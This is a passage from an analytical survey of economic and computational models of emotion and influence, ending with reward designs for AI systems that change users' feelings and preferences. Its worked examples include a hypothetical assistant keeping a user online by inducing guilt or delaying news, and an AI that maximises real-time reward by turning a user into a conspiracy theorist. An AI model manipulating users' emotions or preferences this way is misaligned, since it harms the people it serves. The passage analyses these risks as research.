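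where ω, between 0 and 1, measures the desire to frustrate. To maximize this, each player needs a belief about what the other expects. Under their assumptions, Hu and colleagues derive a single equilibrium, in which the attacker is more likely to jam the device with the best connection than an attacker with no wish to frustrate would be. But frustration has no effect on the player who suffers it. The soldier and the attacker each enjoy disappointing the other, and neither ever loses his temper, so the model describes a motive for provoking people without describing what provoked people do.

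### Valence and action tendency

Psychologists distinguish an emotion's *valence*, how good or bad it feels, from its *action tendency*, what it inclines a person to do. The guilt model includes only valence. Feeling guilty gives a player no new urge in the model, although guilty people often try to repair the harm. The anger model includes only action tendency, because frustration makes Bob want to hurt Ann but does not in itself make him worse off. He would therefore give up nothing to avoid a frustrating situation. Battigalli and colleagues acknowledge that this is an exaggeration, since most psychologists think anger is unpleasant.

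The difference affects how someone could use each emotion. The prospect of guilt is enough to change a choice, whereas a provocation works only if the target becomes angry before he chooses. Dana's guilt during the conversation is closer to the anger model in this respect, but the anger model does not explain the reminder either. In that model, frustration depends on what Bob expected and what he can still get, so reminding him of an insult he already knows about makes him no angrier. The model also understates the harm of provocation, since it includes the money Bob gives up but not the unpleasantness of being angry.

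### Anxiety and the timing of the truth

Anxiety comes from uncertainty about what will happen, and a person feels it while she waits. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a general model of such *anticipatory feelings* in 2001. In the example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg reproduce, a person acts in a first period and learns the outcome in a second. Her utility is the value of the outcome itself plus a feeling during the wait, equal to

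a × (the expected outcome) − b × (the variance of the outcome).

The numbers a and b measure how strongly she reacts to good prospects and to uncertainty. Caplin and Leahy applied the model to investment, where people who buy safe assets are partly paying for peace of mind. This helps explain why they accept such low returns.

A patient has a 50 percent chance of being ill. If illness counts as 1 and health as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of illness, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Once she learns the result, the variance is 0. Her doctor has the result on Monday. If he tells her at once, she has no further anxiety. If he waits until Friday, she spends four days at an anxiety of 0.25b. She believes nothing false during those days, because 50 percent is the right degree of confidence given her evidence. The date makes no difference on average to the other part of the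 formula, since good news would raise her expectations as much as bad news would lower them.

Whoever holds the result can therefore set her level of anxiety without misleading her, and use it for gain. A clinic could charge her up to 0.25b per day for a faster result, selling her relief from anxiety that its own delay had prolonged.

An assistant could keep Dana up in the same way. Suppose it truthfully tells her that her sister's exam result has arrived and that it will read the result out in a few minutes. Dana thinks a pass and a fail are equally likely, cannot look up the result herself, and can do nothing about it tonight. If she feels no anxiety, she goes to bed as before, because leaving is worth 5 to her and staying is worth 3. But if anxiety subtracts 0.25b from the value of going to bed without knowing the result, she stays when b is above 8. She would have gone to bed if the assistant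 had read out the result immediately.

Choosing which facts to reveal is a less reliable way to keep someone anxious than delay. Suppose that a patient has a 10 percent chance of illness, which gives a variance of 0.09. A first test clears four patients in five and leaves the fifth with a 50 percent chance. This accurate result raises the fifth patient's variance to 0.25, but the average across all the patients falls to 0.05. Honest information never increases this kind of anxiety on average, provided that people update their beliefs correctly. A doctor who passed on only worrying results could keep his patients anxious only if they did not know his habit or did not infer that silence was good news. Delay works even on a patient who fully understands what the doctor is doing, as long as she cannot get the result elsewhere.

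These conclusions also depend on variance being the right measure of anxiety. A patient with a 99 percent chance of illness has a variance of about 0.01, so under the formula she is far less anxious than a patient with an even chance. The formula can only represent her dread through its other term, the expected outcome, and delay does not change the average of that term.

### Suspense and surprise

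Battigalli and Dufwenberg define suspense as the pleasure a person feels just before she expects uncertainty to be resolved. In a 2015 model by Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica, surprise depends on how far a belief has just moved, and suspense on how far it may be about to move. A viewer who gives each team an even chance is equally uncertain a week before the match and a minute before the deciding penalty, but she feels suspense only before the penalty.

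Someone who wants to surprise an audience has a reason to reveal the truth in stages. Suppose surprise equals the distance a belief moves. If a viewer starts at 50 percent and learns the result at once, her belief moves by 0.5. If a clue first takes her to 25 or 75 percent, her belief moves by 0.25, then by another 0.375 on average when she learns the result. The average total is 0.625, although her final belief is the same.

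### A caring informer

The patient in the Monday example wants to know her result as soon as possible, but some patients would rather not know. In 2004, Caplin and Leahy modeled a doctor who cares about an anxious patient and decides whether to tell her what he knows. *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience* (Lipnowski and Mathevet, 2015) generalizes the problem to any expert who wants only what is best for the listener. Before learning the facts, the expert commits to a rule for what to say, as the prosecutor does in designing an investigation. The listener knows the rule.

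They distinguish disliking information for its own sake from preferring not to have it. A job candidate about to give a talk may not want to hear about typos in his slides if he can no longer fix them, because knowing would only distract him. If he has his laptop with him, he would want to hear about them.

In one of their formulas, a patient's utility is k times the variance of her beliefs, minus a penalty for treatment that does not fit her condition. A positive k means she dislikes information for its own sake. If she can choose any strength of treatment from 0 to 1, her best choice equals her probability p of being ill, and the average penalty equals the variance. Her average utility is therefore (k − 1) × p(1 − p). If k is between 0 and 1, she dislikes the news but wants it anyway, so the doctor should tell her everything. If k is above 1, he should tell her nothing.

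The best rule can also lie between these extremes. Suppose that k is 1/2, the patient has an even chance of being ill, and the strongest treatment available is 0.6, which is too weak for someone who is certainly ill. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's solution, the doctor recommends the strongest treatment to every ill patient and to about 18 percent of healthy ones, and recommends no treatment to the rest. A patient who is told to take the strongest treatment is about 85 percent sure that she is ill. Her average utility under this rule is about −0.074, compared with −0.080 if the doctor always told the whole truth and −0.125 if he said nothing. A well-meaning doctor thus keeps some patients uncertain to spare their feelings and gives some healthy people a treatment they do not need, though every patient's belief is justified given his rule.

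The rule works only if the doctor sticks to it. Once he knows that a patient is healthy, he would rather tell her so. But if patients expected this, they would take a recommendation of treatment as proof of illness. Lipnowski and Mathevet defend the assumption that he will stick to the rule by noting that regulators set disclosure rules before they know the facts of any case. They also note that patients have a legal right to see their test results, so the doctor's real decision is which tests to run.

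In *Emotional Agency*, Kőszegi examines an informer who cares about another person but cannot show him her evidence directly. To raise his hopes, she shifts her decisions toward the action people associate with good news. A doctor, for example, might prescribe a milder treatment than the illness calls for. This is self-defeating, because undistorted decisions would on average lead to both better feelings and better results.

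For people who dislike information for its own sake but need it to make decisions, an expert can do as well by recommending an action as by explaining the evidence. In the published version of their paper, Lipnowski and Mathevet (2018) apply this result to the debate about whether the law should require full disclosure. They also conclude that a person who struggles with temptation should not know what he is missing. Both conclusions assume that the expert shares the listener's interests. If not, a recommendation alone may not be enough, and the listener has more reason to want the evidence.

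## Hot and cold states: utility that changes with a person's condition

The models of guilt and anger don't explain the effect of a reminder. A modeler can instead use *state-dependent* utility, in which the value of an outcome depends directly on some condition, such as whether Dana is calm or feels guilty. Decision theorists studied it for states of the world, such as whether a patient survives an operation. Behavioral economists also use it for states of the person, such as hunger or anger.

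### What choices leave open

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer both a person's beliefs and her utilities from her choices among bets, if those choices are consistent in certain ways. If she prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it is sunny, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. This assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in either weather. The game theorist Robert Aumann challenged this assumption in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). In his example, Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her.

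*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) considers several ways in which his wife's death might change what money is worth to Mr. Smith. Suppose he thinks her operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A ticket that pays $100 if the operation succeeds is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a ticket that pays $100 if it fails is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies will conclude that he thinks success is twice as likely as failure. Further bets cannot correct the mistake, because what he would pay for them depends only on the product of probability and value. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would pay nothing for a ticket on failure, and the observer would conclude that he is certain she will live.

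Dana's choices are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that leaving is worth 9 − p × k to her, where p is her confidence that her sister expects help and k is how much letting her sister down would bother her. An observer works out that leaving was worth 5 before the remark and 1 after it. The remark may have doubled k from 4 to 8 while p stayed at 1, or raised p from one half to 1 while k stayed at 8. Dana would make the same choices whether the remark put emotional pressure on her by doubling k or gave her new information that raised p.

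Savage replied that Aumann had described the outcomes in too little detail. To Mr. Smith, "$100 and the operation has failed" can be worth less than "$100 and the operation has succeeded". Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require Mr. Smith to rank impossible bets, such as one that pays "$100 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Describing outcomes this way would also rule out state-dependent utility everywhere, including in the economics of insurance, where it is an ordinary assumption.

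The economist Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event they bet on. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss, which makes it harder to draw inferences from his bets. But the effort someone makes to bring about an event is also evidence of what the event is worth to him. Mr. Smith has no influence over the operation, so this kind of evidence is not available in his case.

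Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that many different probabilities can fit the same choices when utility depends on the event. Baccelli favors another of their results, in which Mr. Smith also ranks imaginary lotteries that state the operation's chances for him, so his own beliefs play no part. He might compare an even chance of "success and $50" or "failure and nothing" with an even chance of "success and nothing" or "failure and $100". If he is indifferent, money must be worth half as much to him after a failure. Combining this with his real bets gives the correct probability of one half. But nobody can offer him a real choice between operations with different chances of success, so he can only say what he would prefer. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. Likewise, someone who wants to know whether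 a remark informed Dana or put pressure on her may have to ask her what she already knew.

### Visceral factors

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, is about changes in the state of the person. The economist George Loewenstein uses the term *visceral factors* for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving, moods and emotions. Each of them feels good or bad in itself, and each changes how much a person wants other things. A person with strong visceral factors at work is in a *hot state*, and a person without them is in a *cold state*. The total utility of a plan is the sum, over all times t, of

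u(what she consumes at t, her visceral factors at t, t).

The remark about Dana's sister raises one visceral factor, Dana's guilt, and can do so without changing anything else in the formula. It can therefore lower the value of leaving from 5 to 1 in the reminder version as well as the news version.

A modeler could get the same result by saying that the remark changed Dana's tastes. Loewenstein gives four reasons for keeping visceral factors separate:

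1. They affect well-being directly. Whether someone would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question, but she is plainly better off calm than angry if she consumes the same things.
2. They vary predictably with outside circumstances, such as a smell or a lack of sleep, and do not permanently change how she tends to behave.
3. They usually change faster than tastes do.
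4. They depend on the chemical regulation of the brain, whereas tastes consist of remembered information about what is desirable.

The first reason adds a harm that the anger model left out. Even if Dana had gone to bed despite the remark, feeling guilty would still have been unpleasant. The second reason explains why influence through visceral factors is practical, since a person who controls the circumstances can often produce the feeling.

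Loewenstein then states seven propositions, using that word to stress that they are tentative:

1. The stronger a visceral factor is now, the further a person's behavior departs from what she considers to be in her interest. Someone slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early, while someone very sleepy may fall asleep at the wheel.
2. Visceral factors that she will feel only in the future cause little such departure when she plans. In the evening, she willingly puts the alarm clock across the room.
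3. If a visceral factor becomes stronger both now and later, she becomes keener to have the relevant good now. A hungry person takes food today over more food tomorrow, even if she will be just as hungry then.
4. A current visceral factor has a mild effect on decisions about times when it will be gone. Hungry shoppers buy too many groceries.
5. People underestimate how much visceral factors will affect their own future behavior.
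6. People gradually forget how much visceral factors affected their past behavior, which then puzzles them.
7. Similar patterns hold between people. Someone in a cold state underestimates how much visceral factors affect others, and someone in a hot state becomes less altruistic than she would like to be.

The claim about altruism fits hunger and pain better than it fits guilt or pity, which can make people more generous. Loewenstein himself mentions pity among the emotions that con men exploit.

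Visceral factors could also explain how a reminder works on a fully informed person. Psychologists had usually said that vivid events influence people by making a danger seem more likely. Loewenstein proposes that vividness also strengthens the immediate emotion. Doctors who specialize in organs near the lungs tend to give up smoking. Most doctors already understand the risks, so he thinks the daily sight of blackened lungs affects these specialists through their feelings. People also buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake, when he thinks the objective risk is probably at a low point. As with the EntreMed shares, attention could also explain the doctors' behavior, and homeowners may not know the risk has fallen.

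### Pressing for a decision before the feeling fades

Loewenstein writes that people in many professions succeed by manipulating visceral factors. Car salespeople and estate agents use high-pressure tactics, and con men quickly arouse greed or pity. Interrogators keep prisoners hungry, thirsty or short of sleep. Lawyers who question a witness before a trial cover background first and save the damaging questions until the witness is tired. Labor negotiators often work around the clock as a strike deadline approaches, although they rarely learn anything new in those last sessions. Loewenstein suggests both sides may realize that they will concede more readily when sleep is the reward.

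Loewenstein notices that sellers and recruiters of this kind insist on immediate action. They say that someone else will buy the house or that the discount ends today, and they require new recruits to sign at the introductory meeting instead of at home. He presumes that they do this because they know visceral factors tend to subside. He offers these cases as illustrations, and many of them combine emotional pressure with something else. A false claim that another buyer is waiting is deception, and an interrogator who offers sleep in return for a confession is also offering a reward. The purest case of emotional pressure is a seller who says only true things and asks for an answer while the customer is still excited.

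*The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* (Rick and Loewenstein, 2008) distinguishes *expected* emotions, which a person predicts she will feel as a result of her decision, from *immediate* emotions, which she feels while deciding. A one-day sale probably works because people expect to regret missing it. A charity that makes potential donors feel guilty about what they waste uses an immediate emotion. The guilt in psychological games is an expected emotion, while Dana's is an immediate one.

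### Projection bias

Misjudging in one state how one would feel or act in another is the *hot-cold empathy gap*, which psychologists and economists have tested in laboratory experiments. In 2003, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, put it into a formula. A person's predicted utility from an outcome is

(1 − α) × its utility in her future state + α × its utility in her current state,

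where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the *projection bias*. With an α of 0 she predicts correctly, and with an α of 1 she expects her tastes to stay exactly as they are. In between, she knows in which direction her tastes will change but underestimates how far.

Suppose Dana's α is 0.6, and early in the evening, while calm, she imagines the assistant mentioning her sister. The guilt will lower the value of leaving by 4, but she predicts a drop of only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. She expects leaving to feel worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4, which is more than the 3 for staying. Because she is confident that she will leave anyway, she does not set a timer to close the chat at eleven. When the remark comes, leaving feels worth 1 and she stays. If her α were below 0.5, she would have predicted that she would stay.

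In this model, Dana cannot correct for her bias, because Loewenstein and colleagues assume that people are completely unaware of it. They recognize that people sometimes know in general that they have this bias, as when a shopper makes a rule not to buy food while hungry, and they regard their assumption as a simple starting point.

The bias also works in the other direction, making an excited buyer overestimate how long her excitement will last. Suppose a tent will last for ten trips, each worth 5 to her on average, and costs 60. She should not buy it, because the trips are worth only 50 in total. On an average day, she makes the right decision. But on a day when she is so enthusiastic that a trip seems worth 9, an α of 0.5 leads her to predict 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 per trip. The tent then seems worth 70, so she buys it.

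By the same reasoning, she would undervalue the tent on a gloomy day, so a customer with one chance to buy may err either way. With many chances, she is more likely to err by buying, because she can return another day after a mistaken refusal but usually cannot undo a purchase. A single day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to leave her with a tent she should not have bought. Loewenstein and colleagues infer that sellers have an incentive to create excitement with hype, displays or music, and to make buying quick while the excitement lasts.

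### Cues and willpower

In two other models, a hot state does more than cause bad predictions. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004), the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel model a drug user who begins each period in a cold mode and chooses what to do, such as going to a party or staying at home. That choice and her history of drug use determine the probability that a cue will put her into a hot mode, in which she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. In the cold mode she chooses rationally, knowing how likely each activity is to trigger the hot mode.

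Suppose that Dana enjoys chatting with the assistant, which adds 1 to the value of her evening, and that the remark makes her stay automatically. If q is the probability of the remark, opening the chat is worth 1 + 5(1 − q) + 3q = 6 − 2q to her. Not opening it is worth 5, so she opens it whenever q is below one half. Unlike the Dana with projection bias, she understands the risk perfectly and still sometimes stays up when she would rather not. Leaving is still worth 5 to her after the remark, but the remark stops her from acting on that value.

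George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue's *Animal Spirits* (2004) allows for partial control. A deliberative system evaluates the options, an affective system pulls toward one of them, and resisting the pull takes willpower. The person chooses the option with the highest value of

deliberative utility − h × (the strongest affective pull − the pull of this option).

The number h measures how hard it is for Dana to use willpower, and it rises when she is tired, stressed or distracted. Suppose the remark makes her affective system favor staying over leaving by 4. Leaving is then worth 5 − 4h, so she stays if h is above one half. She would resist the remark in the morning with an h of 0.3 and give in late at night with an h of 1, although her guilt and beliefs are the same at both times. An influencer who cannot make her feel guiltier can therefore wait until she is tired, much as the lawyer waits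 for the witness.

### A seller who can excite buyers

Some laws let customers cancel certain purchases within a few days, and others make them wait before a purchase becomes final. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that such *cooling-off* laws counteract projection bias and give sellers less reason to hype their products. They do not consider how sellers would change their prices in response. Michel and Stenzel (2019), in *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies*, model this price change for a single seller whose customers are only sometimes motivated to use the product.

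Suppose a customer orders a cooking kit that arrives a week later. It is worth 100 to her if she is enthusiastic when it arrives and 40 if she is not. Every customer has an even chance of being enthusiastic on any given day, so the kit is worth 70 on average. With an α of 0.5, however, an enthusiastic customer predicts a value of 85 and an unenthusiastic one predicts 55. If the kit costs the seller 30 to make, he can sell to everyone at 55 for a profit of 25 per potential customer, or charge 85 and sell only to the enthusiastic half for an average profit of 27.5. He therefore charges 85, and his buyers lose 15 each on average.

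Now suppose the law requires a cooling-off period, and customers must confirm the order a week later, before the kit is shipped. At a price of 85, only the quarter who are enthusiastic both times confirm, and the seller's average profit falls to 13.75. He earns more by lowering the price to 55. Everyone then orders and confirms, and customers gain 15 on average. The law helps them by making the high price less profitable than the low one, without stopping anyone from buying.

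If customers can return the kit on arrival, they decide whether to keep it once they know how they feel. The seller's best price is then 70. Even unenthusiastic customers order, because they predict that the kit will be worth 70 if their mood improves, and they can return it otherwise. Half of the customers keep it and gain 30 each, which averages 15 across all customers.

The results depend on what the kit costs to make. The table gives the average gain per potential customer, ignoring the costs of delay and returns.

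| Cost of making the kit | No policy | Cooling-off period | Right to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | −7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 42 | −7.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 60 | −7.5 | −3.75 | 0 |

If the kit costs the seller 42, a right to return lets him charge 100 to customers who are enthusiastic both times. The kit really is worth 100 to them, so they gain nothing. If it costs him 60, he would lose money by selling to everyone at 55, so he charges 85 even with a cooling-off period, and the customers who confirm still overpay. Michel and Stenzel show that neither policy is always better. They also find that sellers do not always offer returns voluntarily when customers would benefit from them.

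In this model, enthusiasm comes and goes by chance. In an earlier version of their paper, Loewenstein and colleagues modeled a seller who can create it. In the cooking kit example, suppose that the seller, whose costs are again 30, can use hype to make every customer enthusiastic when she orders but can't influence how she feels a week later. With no policy, he sells to everyone at 85 and earns 55 per customer instead of 27.5, so he would pay up to 27.5 per customer for hype. With a cooling-off period, half of the customers are still enthusiastic a week later and confirm at 85, so he earns 27.5 instead of 25 and hype is worth only 2.5. With a right to return, he charges 100 and half of the customers keep the kit, so he earns 35 instead of 20 and hype is worth 15.

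In this example, a cooling-off period therefore discourages hype more than a right to return does. But if hype costs the seller almost nothing, he will use it under either policy. Customers then lose 7.5 on average with a cooling-off period and break even with a right to return. The cooling-off period gives no protection if he can excite customers again just before they confirm, because they will all pay 85.

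A right to cancel can also help customers who never get carried away. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009), in *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection*, show that it makes a seller's advice more credible. This benefit comes through customers' beliefs, and a return policy can provide it while also protecting them from a passing mood. Neither kind of law would help Dana much, because she cannot get back an hour of lost sleep.

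### Whether the cold self should decide

Judging whether the assistant harmed Dana requires deciding whether leaving was worth 5 or 1. Loewenstein's 1996 paper gives reasons to prefer the calm valuation. The far-sighted self is more constant over time, and Loewenstein suggests that it can in a sense represent the person's tastes with visceral factors removed as far as possible. Hot states do not form a lasting point of view. For example, a person who sleeps late may put the alarm clock across the room every evening, but she rarely disables it to help the next morning's sleepy self. People in hot states also often agree with the cold judgment. Someone with a phobia typically knows that the thing she fears is harmless.

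Bernheim and Rangel defend the cold mode with evidence from neuroscience. They argue that addictive drugs disrupt the process by which the brain forecasts pleasure, so an addict's choices in the hot mode are poor evidence of what is good for her. Because this argument rests on a malfunction rather than a general preference for calmness, it does not automatically extend to Dana, who can feel guilty about her sister without anything in her brain malfunctioning.

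The argument against relying on the cold self is that people in a cold state often do not know what the hot state is like. In a 1984 study that Loewenstein describes, most of the pregnant women surveyed wanted to avoid anesthesia during childbirth, but most of them changed their minds once labor began, including women who had given birth before. In a 1988 study, 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept a grueling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42 percent of cancer patients. Loewenstein and colleagues think it natural to conclude that a day of life becomes more valuable when death is near, and that healthy people fail to appreciate this. They add that this casts doubt on living wills, in which healthy people decide how doctors should treat them when they are ill. The childbirth study followed the same women, but the chemotherapy study compared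 different people, so it does not show that anyone changed their mind.

Loewenstein's seventh proposition raises a similar doubt about Dana. If people in a cold state give too little weight to what others are feeling, calm Dana may have undervalued her sister's distress when she settled on the number 5. Her guilt might then partly correct that mistake. Defenders of the cold self could object that a correction should not depend on an assistant's interest in keeping her online, but this objection to the assistant's motives does not show that 5 was the right number.

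In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a standard that does not favor either state. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when both are available. An analyst may disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Dana leaves when calm and stays when she feels guilty, and in the reminder version she misunderstands nothing, so the standard does not rank either option above the other.

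In their model of projection bias, Loewenstein and colleagues use another standard, the person's utility in the state she is in when the outcome arrives. Much of the benefit of going to bed comes the next day. If Dana's guilt would disappear as soon as she closed the chat, leaving would be worth 5. But with an α of 0.6, she predicts 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 while she feels guilty, so she mistakenly stays, which is worth 3. If the guilt would last through the next day, leaving would be worth only 1 and she would be right to stay. Under this standard, whether she made a mistake depends on how long guilt lasts, which researchers can try to measure. An assistant that prolonged her guilt could make staying the correct choice, but she would get 3 instead of the 5 she could have had if it had never mentioned her sister.

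## Models in which a machine's actions change a person's state

An assistant in a long conversation can try to influence the user's feelings with every reply and adjust to how the user took the last one, while a seller may get only one chance to excite a customer. A model of such a conversation needs a rule for how each of the machine's actions changes the person's feelings. A Markov decision process already has rules for how actions change the state, so several groups of computer scientists have made the person's feelings part of the state.

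### Affect control theory and BayesAct

*Affect Control Processes* (Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, 2013) presents BayesAct, a program built on the sociologist David Heise's *affect control theory*. In this theory, every kind of person and behavior has a rating on three scales, from bad to good, weak to strong, and calm to active. The ratings come from surveys and range from −4.3 to 4.3. On average, English speakers rate a professor at (1.7, 1.8, 0.5) and a student at (1.8, 0.7, 1.2), which means they see students as about as good as professors, but weaker and more active.

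These settled ratings are *fundamental sentiments*. Events create *transient impressions* that can differ from them. If a professor yells at a student, observers briefly see the professor as much less nice, slightly less powerful and more agitated. The theory predicts the size of such shifts with equations that researchers fitted to survey ratings of a few hundred short event descriptions. The gap between the settled and the momentary ratings is the *deflection*:

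D = Σ wᵢ × (fᵢ − τᵢ)²

Here f is a fundamental sentiment, τ is the matching transient impression and w is a weight, usually 1. The sum has nine terms, three each for the person acting, the behavior and the person acted on. Suppose the yelling moves the impression of the professor to (0.2, 1.5, 1.5). The professor's three terms then add 1.5² + 0.3² + 1² = 3.34 to the deflection.

According to the theory, people find deflection unpleasant and act to reduce it, so a professor is more likely to advise a student than to yell. Deflection is not the same as feeling bad, because the differences are squared and an impression better than the settled one raises deflection as much as one that is worse by the same amount. Someone with a low opinion of herself should therefore find praise unsettling.

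BayesAct uses the theory to plan. Its state contains the fundamental sentiments, the transient impressions and the facts of the task, such as a student's skill level. The program cannot observe feelings directly, so the model is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. The program assigns a probability to each possible state and revises the probabilities as the user responds. To predict what the user will do, BayesAct assumes that a behavior becomes exponentially less likely as its deflection rises. The Boltzmann-rational model has the same form, except that a behavior becomes exponentially more likely as its utility rises.

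Each of the program's actions has two parts, what to do and how to deliver it. A tutor can set the same exercise as a command, rated (−0.1, 1.3, 1.6), or as a suggestion, rated (1.8, 1.4, 0.8). The program chooses both parts to maximize

reward = task reward − c × (f − τ)²,

where the last term is the squared gap between sentiments and impressions, and c sets how much it matters. Hoey and colleagues leave the best balance between the two terms to further research. Feelings also affect the task reward indirectly. In the tutoring program, for instance, the designers assumed that a student is less likely to gain skill when deflection is high.

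In this model, a reminder can affect a person's emotions. The assistant's remark to Dana is a behavior toward her, with its own ratings, and it shifts her momentary impression of herself even if she already knew about her sister, because the equations have no variable for what she knew. In affect control theory, emotions come from the gap between that impression and a person's settled view of herself.

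Hoey and colleagues tried the tutor on 20 people, mostly engineering students, who practiced questions from a graduate admissions exam. After each answer, a student could click on a remark, such as a complaint that the question was too hard, and the tutor replied. BayesAct chose the replies for ten students, and the program picked them at random from the same set for the other ten. After about 20 minutes, the BayesAct group rated their tutor better on understanding their mood, natural dialogue and overall satisfaction, and found its responses less awkward. The average deflection was 2.9 with BayesAct and 4.5 with random replies. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the session or how emotionally connected they felt.

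Random replies are a weak comparison, since the set included a remark suggesting that the student might be too stupid for the exercise. The students also only gave their opinion on whether the tutor would improve their skills. The pilot is decent evidence that the program can avoid emotional blunders, but it provides little evidence on whether steering a student's feelings helps her learn.

The second application, a system that prompts people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands, ran only in simulation. Hoey and colleagues assumed that a prompt restores the person's awareness of the task when deflection is low and tends to confuse her when it is high. Prompts in one fixed style worked as well as BayesAct for a simulated person who saw herself as a patient, but significantly worse for one who saw herself as an elder or a boss. BayesAct could thus infer how the person saw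 herself and adapt its prompts, although the simulation had assumed that unsuitable prompts do harm.

The same planner could also be used to manipulate people. Hoey and colleagues point out that a program with enough computing time could look for actions slightly outside social norms that raise its own reward without revealing that it is doing so. They list manipulative agents among the uses they plan to investigate. The reward function does not prevent manipulation. If the task reward is higher for longer conversations and c is small, the program will upset a user whenever this keeps her talking.

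### What newer systems reward

More recent systems often use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their designers have to decide which feelings to reward.

*Aura* (2026) also uses a POMDP, in this case to adapt a language model's responses to the user. The model has four states, in which the user can be engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. The program can reframe, clarify, simplify, change the pace, calm the user down or carry on as before. It earns reward when the user is engaged and loses reward in the other three states. It also loses a little reward for each intervention, to discourage constant intervention. The model has no separate state for a user who stays in the conversation out of guilt. If the program's sensors classed her as engaged, the program would earn reward for her staying.

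*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) trains a language model on the emotions of a simulated user. The model generates several replies to the same message, and the simulator produces the user's next message and emotion for each. A reply's reward depends on how much better the user feels after it than after the alternatives, so a reply gets no credit for a user who was cheerful anyway. However, the quality of the training is limited by how accurately the simulator predicts people's feelings.

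*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) uses a reinforcement learner to choose posts only after a user has had three or more days of mostly negative or neutral mood. Until then, an ordinary recommendation model chooses them. The learner is meant to help the user recover, and part of its reward is a fixed bonus each time her mood goes from negative to neutral or positive. Unless another part of the reward penalizes declines, the learner gets more bonuses from a user whose mood keeps falling and recovering than from one who recovers once and stays well.

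Other researchers include emotion without letting the machine change it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests customer-service agents with a simulated user whose emotion stays fixed for the whole conversation. How she expresses it depends on what has been said, and she can leave unsatisfied, but no reply can calm her down or make her angrier. The test can show whether an agent copes with an angry customer, but not whether it makes customers angry. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) instead use emotion as a learned way for an artificial agent to shift priority among its own goals.

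In all the systems that can change a user's feelings, the designer wrote the reward. It reflects the user's view of being cheered up, kept engaged or made to feel guilty only as far as the designer anticipated that view.

### The dynamic-reward Markov decision process

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the user's evaluation instead, and allow the machine to change it. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

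- S is the set of states of the outside world.
- Θ is the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, and the paper names preferences, beliefs and emotions as examples.
- A is the set of actions the AI can take.
- T gives the probability of each next pair of world state and cognitive state, given the current pair and the AI's action.
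- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how a person in state θ evaluates the AI's taking action a in world state s and bringing about s′.

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A DR-MDP has one for each cognitive state the person can be in, so the person can evaluate the same event differently in different states. Each reward function covers every event, including those that happen while the person is in another state. When Dana is calm, for example, she can have a view about what the assistant should do when she feels guilty.

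A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in every situation. For any single θ, the best policy has the highest expected total of R_θ. If one policy is best for every cognitive state that the person could reach, it is the natural choice. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to make a moral decision, outside the mathematics, about which R_θ the AI should maximize.

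### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them puts him in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he values seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. In his influenced state, he values seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. No policy is best under both sets of values, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

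*Real-time reward* adds up Bob's evaluations at each moment, each made from the state he is in at that moment. Suppose he starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times. If it does nothing each time, the total is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories each time, he rates the first showing −100, but he has changed by the second, so the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. With only two steps it would do nothing, because doing nothing totals 20 and showing him conspiracy theories totals 0. Over ten steps, showing them totals 800 and doing nothing totals 100.

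*Initial reward* scores every step by the wishes Bob had in his starting state. If he starts in his natural state, the AI leaves him alone. If he starts in the influenced state, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his natural state, it ignores his new wishes and influences him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the system on Bob's latest opinions would not necessarily help, since the influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

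The totals over three steps are:

| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward, Bob starts natural | 30 | 100 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts natural | 30 | −300 |
| Initial reward, Bob starts influenced | −300 | 300 |
| Final reward, Bob starts natural | 30 | 300 |

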